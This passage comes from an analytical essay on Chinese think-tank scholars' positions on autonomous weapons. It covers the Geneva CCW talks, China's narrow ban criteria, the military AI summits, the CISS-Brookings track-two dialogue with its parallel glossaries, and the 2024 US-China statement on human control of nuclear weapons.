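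The United States gave air defense systems such as Phalanx and Patriot as examples of useful autonomy. The three authors do not examine how much control operators have over these systems, but Qiao-Franco co-wrote an article with Bode, Huelss and others that does, *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). It reports that operators of automated weapons often have only a short time to veto an attack, and that air defense systems have already weakened human control in practice.

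The Group of Thirteen wants a binding treaty. Its members are Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, Palestine, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Uruguay and Venezuela. Six of them began working together in June 2021 because they found the Non-Aligned Movement, a much larger group of mostly developing countries, too slow on the issue. The group wants to prohibit the development, trade, deployment and use of lethal autonomous weapons, and to make standards of predictability, reliability and explainability legally binding.

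Chen, Zhu and colleagues trace the split partly to differences in weapons capacity. Rich countries have invested in military automation since the 1970s and want to keep their advantage. Some also expect a shortage of soldiers as their populations shrink. Countries that cannot catch up have more to gain from a treaty that restricts everyone.

They also think negotiating resources matter. At the sessions they observed, some poorer countries sent one delegate or an intern, and some stayed away from certain discussions. They argue that such delegations struggle to work out what degree of control is appropriate and resent the rich countries' weapons programs. Some turn for advice to campaigners, who favor a ban. *Strained missions*, a separate study based on interviews with diplomats in Geneva, supports part of this argument, finding that small states have limited expertise and resources for the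 talks. But a lack of staff better explains why a country stays silent than why it supports a ban. One official from a developing country told Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su that many countries did not see the issue as a priority.

The remaining cause is experience of weapons testing. The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons on Pacific islands, and a Russian general said in 2017 that his country had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. Palestine's delegation feared that rich countries would test autonomous weapons abroad too. The Pacific islands are an odd example, because none of the places used for those tests belongs to the Group of Thirteen. Kazakhstan is a member, and the Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear weapons there, but the paper does not mention it.

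Twenty-one interviews can show what reasons diplomats give for their countries' positions, but not which cause matters most, especially since the US-led group differs from the Group of Thirteen in all three respects at once. The authors do not say which countries their interviewees represented. They cite only two interviews individually, both dated April 2017, four years before the first six members of the Group of Thirteen came together.

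Wealth also predicts states' positions less well than the authors suggest. Austria is rich but has pressed for a protocol. In *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, Hoppenbrouwers (2024) notes that action has shifted from the expert group to new venues, including a meeting Austria sponsored in Vienna.

Chen Qi, Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues predicted that moral pressure might produce a new protocol, but probably not one that imposed strict human control. No protocol exists yet, but the drafting so far mostly supports their forecast. An earlier draft called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, much as the Group of Thirteen had wanted. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that this language had disappeared. The draft that states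 considered in September still recognized the need for human control and judgment, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command", and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to adopt it or something stronger. The late cuts that Austria complained of came after that.

### China's place in the papers

The coalition report puts China in neither group. China's position has something in common with each, as the table shows.

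| Issue | US-led group | Group of Thirteen | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | Voluntary good practices | Binding protocol | Binding ban on a narrow class, once conditions are ripe |
| Development of the weapons | Allowed, with safeguards | Prohibited | Outside the ban proposed in April 2018 |
| Human control | No fixed standard | Legal standards for predictability, reliability and explainability | Required for acceptable weapons, with measures left to each state |

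China has a large arms industry and enough diplomats to follow the talks closely. By the study's reasoning it should side with the United States, yet it supports a ban. China would therefore be a valuable test of the study's explanation, but the study does not use it as one. It cites only China's 2021 paper, for its proposals on accountability and operator training, alongside NATO and American documents that also favor ethical guidelines. It does not mention the five criteria, although China set them out again for the July 2022 session, where, according to the study, ten states of the rival group presented a draft protocol.

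Qiao-Franco knew that China's definition is narrow, since Bode and colleagues call it narrow, as do Qiao-Franco and Bode. The coalition report may omit this simply because it compares two opposed groups. Where it was published may also have mattered, since Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, edited it, but nothing in the report shows that she removed anything.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues are far more direct about the United States. They do not find the Pentagon's promises about nuclear command very credible, because American officials avoid discussing AI upgrades to aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. They still favor cooperation, and suggest that China and the United States agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is close to what the two presidents affirmed in 2024.

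Zhu and Chen (2022) come closest to official language in *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future*, a short article for Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. They praise China as a "responsible power", credit Xi Jinping's initiatives with "vital leadership" in AI governance and criticize American technology restrictions. They mention combat in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh as a spur to an AI arms race, but propose no rule for weapons.

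### The summits in The Hague and Seoul

In February 2023 the Dutch government hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. About 2,000 people from 100 countries attended. Zhu and Su noticed that speakers were more interested in regulating how armies behave than in restricting what weapons they own. They suggested this was because nobody knew enough to define the weapons, and because advanced countries may have wanted to secure their lead before accepting limits on equipment. They also thought the United States was promoting "responsible AI" partly to gain influence over the rules.

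An American defense official had complained that China and Russia had not published their procedures for keeping military AI safe. Zhu and Su replied that the United States has more experience with the technology, so it naturally wrote its policies sooner. This could explain China's delay, but not the secrecy about weapons reviews that the Lieber Institute analysis still found in 2026.

Zhu and Su describe AI governance as increasingly centered on Western-led groups that marginalize China. They report that more than 60 countries endorsed the summit's call to action but do not mention that China was one of them. China's endorsement complicates their account because the United States supported the same text, at a Western-hosted meeting.

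China attended the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse its "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries supported. This decision fits Zhu and Su's distrust of Western-led rules better than China's conduct in The Hague does. China's preference for the CCW cannot by itself explain the change, since both summits took place outside it. The Seoul text was more detailed, which may have made China more cautious, although neither text was legally binding.

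### How typical the authors are

In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) map the Chinese debate using official, military and academic sources. They identify three principles: basing ethics more on state sovereignty than on universal rules, giving priority to human control led by the Communist Party, and using ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security.

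Zhu, Chen and their co-authors only partly fit this pattern. They apply distinction and proportionality as general rules and rely heavily on Western scholarship. They discuss human control as a problem of training, testing and reaction time, and do not ask whether the humans in control answer to the Party. But they treat the American language of "responsible AI" as a means of gaining power, which is closer to the sovereignty-based view. They also do not discuss the five criteria, which leaves China's position ambiguous, whether or not they intended this.

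Chinese experts broadly share their worry about AI's effect on nuclear stability, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute that cites a 2019 text from the Tsinghua center. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reviewed 58 journal articles that Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics published from 2016 to 2020. These writers also expected AI to improve detection, which could expose a country's hidden missiles.

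## What the dialogue with Brookings produced

Fu Ying, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng also took part in the center's track-two dialogue with the Brookings Institution, where they discussed their ideas with Americans with experience inside the Pentagon. In track-two dialogues, experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. CISS and Brookings organized this one with the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity.

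### How the talks began and changed

Accounts differ on when the dialogue began. Zhu wrote in 2021 that it had been running since June 2019, while CISS dates the first round to October 23, 2019, in Beijing. In the webinar transcript in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian recalls Brookings proposing the talks to Fu after a forum in July 2019. Zhu's June date may refer to earlier planning, but October is the safer date for the first meeting.

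Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, told the webinar that he had worried about an arms race between two countries that barely communicated. He hoped they could agree on norms that would later spread to other states, as he thought had happened with nuclear weapons. In the Geneva talks, by contrast, all the parties negotiate at once.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos especially useful, because a country that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to be less careful itself. The teams also discussed hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, avoided revealing whether the weapon that malfunctioned was Chinese or American. Later, Chinese and American participants played on the same teams.

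The participants were unofficial but had ties to their governments. Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, was the Chinese project lead in 2021. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in later years, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. The two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, according to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024).

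The table lists the subjects of some of the 14 rounds held by February 2026. The entries for the tenth, thirteenth and fourteenth rounds come from announcements by CISS (2024), CISS (2025) and CISS (2026).

| Round | Date | Place | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | October 2019, February 2020, October 2020 | Beijing, Munich, online | Targets, human oversight, data, norms |
| 5 | October 2021 | Online | Definitions, five escalation scenarios |
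| 9 | February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | June 2024 | Bali | 23 terms, a crisis simulation, official talks |
| 12 | February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | November 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

The dialogue began with weapons that choose and attack targets, the subject of the Geneva talks. By 2025 its participants were spending much of their time on AI systems that escape human control and on terrorists or criminals who misuse them.

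### What John Allen reported in 2020

Allen's half of the Noema essay lists four subjects from the first three meetings. The first was "off-limits targets", where the teams asked whether to bar AI-enabled weapons from attacking certain targets or operating in certain areas. The second was proportionality and human oversight, where they looked for ways to avoid unintended escalation. The third, "off-limits data", included limits on training data and a possible agreement not to corrupt another country's data in ways that make its systems mistake civilian targets for military ones. The fourth was the role China and the United States should play in building international norms.

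According to Fu and Allen, both teams agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality. Both developers and operators would need training and would bear responsibility. The teams also agreed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the talks should continue.

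These points did not settle the hardest questions, including how much oversight is appropriate, which also divides the delegations in Geneva. Allen reported no agreed list of forbidden targets and no rule on data, and he stressed that the experts' shared views were not necessarily those of their governments. He still thought the timing was good, because armies had not yet deployed most of these weapons widely and would be less willing to give them up once they had.

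The idea of off-limits targets reappeared in later proposals on cyberattacks. In April 2024, Kahl and his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass suggested that the two governments discuss AI-enabled threats to critical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and electrical grids. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposed protected categories of infrastructure and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A rule based on these proposals would not cover the missile strike near a dam that Zhu and his colleagues described in 2023.

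### Two glossaries

The participants found early on that each side was unsure what the other meant by basic terms. A promise to keep weapons under "human control", for example, achieves little if one side means approving every strike and the other means being able to call off an attack. In 2021 Zhu proposed a US-China glossary of AI terms, modeled on an earlier one on nuclear security. Xiao later cited another precedent, the glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

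CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams reached a "joint interpretation" of 25, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Xiao and Zhu call this consensus, but on August 30, 2024, the teams published two parallel glossaries with each side's own definitions, often taken from its country's official documents. The consensus therefore seems to have been about what each side meant by the terms rather than about a common definition. Dong Ting, a fellow at the center, defended this approach, saying, "It's about understanding why we define things differently" (quoted in Xu, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, 2025).

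CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains 26 entries on weapons, unmanned vehicles, AI technology, command, and relations between humans and machines. The working group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

In its entry on autonomous weapons, the group copied passages from China's July 2022 working paper. The entry explains the purpose of autonomy and repeats the paper's two categories and its case against a general ban, but does not define what makes a weapon autonomous. The five criteria for unacceptable weapons appear under "weapons system", where the English text says that such weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" them. The verb "meet" supports the reading that China would ban only weapons that meet all five.

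The American team used the Pentagon's definition. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator", even if someone supervises it and can override it. Under this definition, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radar vehicles by itself is autonomous even if someone can recall it.

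The weapons that China describes as unacceptable are a far narrower class than those the Pentagon defines as autonomous, but the comparison is not quite fair because the Pentagon's definition does not prohibit anything. China's acceptable category probably includes many weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous, although the glossary sets no lower limit for it. The closest thing to a broad Chinese definition is the entry on "intelligent weapons", which have "a certain level of autonomous decision-making" and can recognize, track and attack targets. The group based this entry on two decades of Chinese scholarship. The American glossary has no equivalent and defines only intelligence in unmanned systems. This difference may be part of what Xiao and Zhu meant when they reported that the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

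The Chinese entry on meaningful human control is stricter than China's official position. The group notes that the phrase "is not an official military term" and takes it to mean that humans confirm critical steps, including the last one before a strike. A person would have to approve a loitering munition's dive, not just be able to recall it. China's working paper requires only that acceptable weapons stay under human control and that people can suspend them. The American entry calls for informed, conscious decisions, sufficient information, and proper design, testing and training, but does not explicitly require confirmation before each strike.

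Other Chinese entries in the glossary are looser about the human role. Controllability, also called "human control", means that people can supervise a system and stop it. The Chinese edition's source notes list China's December 2021 position paper as one source for this entry. In the entry on the chain of decision, the AI system itself checks that a target is lawful. The glossary is therefore weak evidence that the center wants a person to approve every attack, and even weaker evidence that the Chinese government does.

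In February 2025 the teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risks and then defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American additions include "loss of control" and "strategic stability".

### Proposals by Xiao Qian, Zhu Rongsheng and Sun Chenghao

Xiao and Zhu published their article in April 2024, shortly before the first official US-China talks on AI. They expected the governments to avoid military AI because it was too sensitive, and wanted unofficial dialogues to do the preparatory work on it. They suggested studying the legal basis for cooperation and looking for rules that would keep the nuclear balance stable.

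Xiao and Zhu's most concrete proposal was to classify weapons by autonomy and intelligence, and to use public information to place existing weapons in these categories. This would improve on Fu's undefined five-level scale, because sorting real weapons would quickly show whether two experts could agree on a category. But Xiao and Zhu did not say what duties should come with each category, so their scheme, like Fu's, would not restrict any weapon.

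In November 2025 Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the center, each contributed to a joint article with Kahl and Melanie Sisson of Brookings. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: what starts it, what the machines do, what harm results and how states respond. She suggests that governments prioritize dangers by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios or by how soon the technology will be ready. Sun replies that nobody has enough data to calculate the probabilities, and prefers to start with technology close to deployment while watching for surprises.

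Sun also proposed different degrees of human control for different tasks. For nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, a person should either take part in each decision or supervise and be able to intervene. Some surveillance and supply systems could gradually run with less human involvement. Sun warned that in many systems the person gives only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Sun wanted states to be able to demonstrate that human control is real, which China's 2022 paper did not require.

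Both Chinese authors called for "red lines" but meant different things. Sun wanted the major powers to agree on military uses of AI that are strictly off limits. Xiao wanted China and the United States to mark out areas too sensitive for cooperation, stop enlarging them, and work together on AI safety outside them. To restrain an arms race, Sun suggested advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations.

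Kahl argued that any such agreement would be hard to verify, because a drone that uses AI looks much like one that does not, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could expose military secrets. He favored steps that need little verification, such as notifying each other of exercises with drone swarms and requiring human authorization for any use of weapons when the two militaries meet in peacetime.

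### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In a March 2023 paper, Zhu, Chen and their colleagues suggested that China and the United States agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their commitment was narrower than the paper's proposal, because AI could still help to detect incoming missiles or advise the people who decide.

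The public evidence of a link between the dialogue and the Lima statement is circumstantial. The best evidence would be testimony from officials who negotiated the statement, or a report from one of the think tanks to its government with similar language. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the two teams agreed humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The official observers could have passed this view on to both governments. At the 2025 webinar, Kahl said the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but did not say that the dialogue had caused it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, credited the glossary, but it is unlikely to have been the cause, since neither side's 2024 edition had an entry on nuclear command.

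The principle was also older than the dialogue. In September 2019, a month before the first round, the head of the Pentagon's AI center said publicly that humans would keep control of nuclear launches. Zhu quoted him in 2021 and added that scholars' plans for controlling military AI generally ruled out its use in nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) traces the agreement to the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) reported a claim that a different unofficial (track-two) dialogue had helped put AI on the presidents' agenda in 2023.

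American officials had already accepted the principle, so if the dialogue had any influence, it probably made Beijing more willing to state the principle jointly. The timing fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

### The Chinese military and the official talks

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, doubted that Chinese calls for talks meant much.

In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), he wrote that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss the risks of military AI, and that the Chinese side had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. He argued that the foreign ministry's statements at the UN could not replace such talks, because the military belongs to the Communist Party, not the government. In his view, China gained a good reputation by calling for dialogue without accepting the burdens of taking part.

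Xiao conceded part of his point at the webinar, though not in direct reply to him. She said that the government "may not be ready to discuss this very directly right now" and that academics should go ahead and prepare. The Chinese team included military scholars, which shows that people close to the armed forces were willing to talk unofficially, but these scholars could not commit the military to anything or fill the gap in what it publishes. Schneider told the same audience that the United States had released its policies on military AI and that she was still waiting for China's.

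The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 had modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). More than two years passed without another round. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. The two sides held a first AI dialogue that September as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

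Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round for November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. It is unclear whether the November round took place. Xiao had proposed emergency contact points for AI incidents earlier in September, but in 2025 Kahl had already suggested something similar for military accidents. Neither Chinese announcement mentions weapons or talks between the two militaries.
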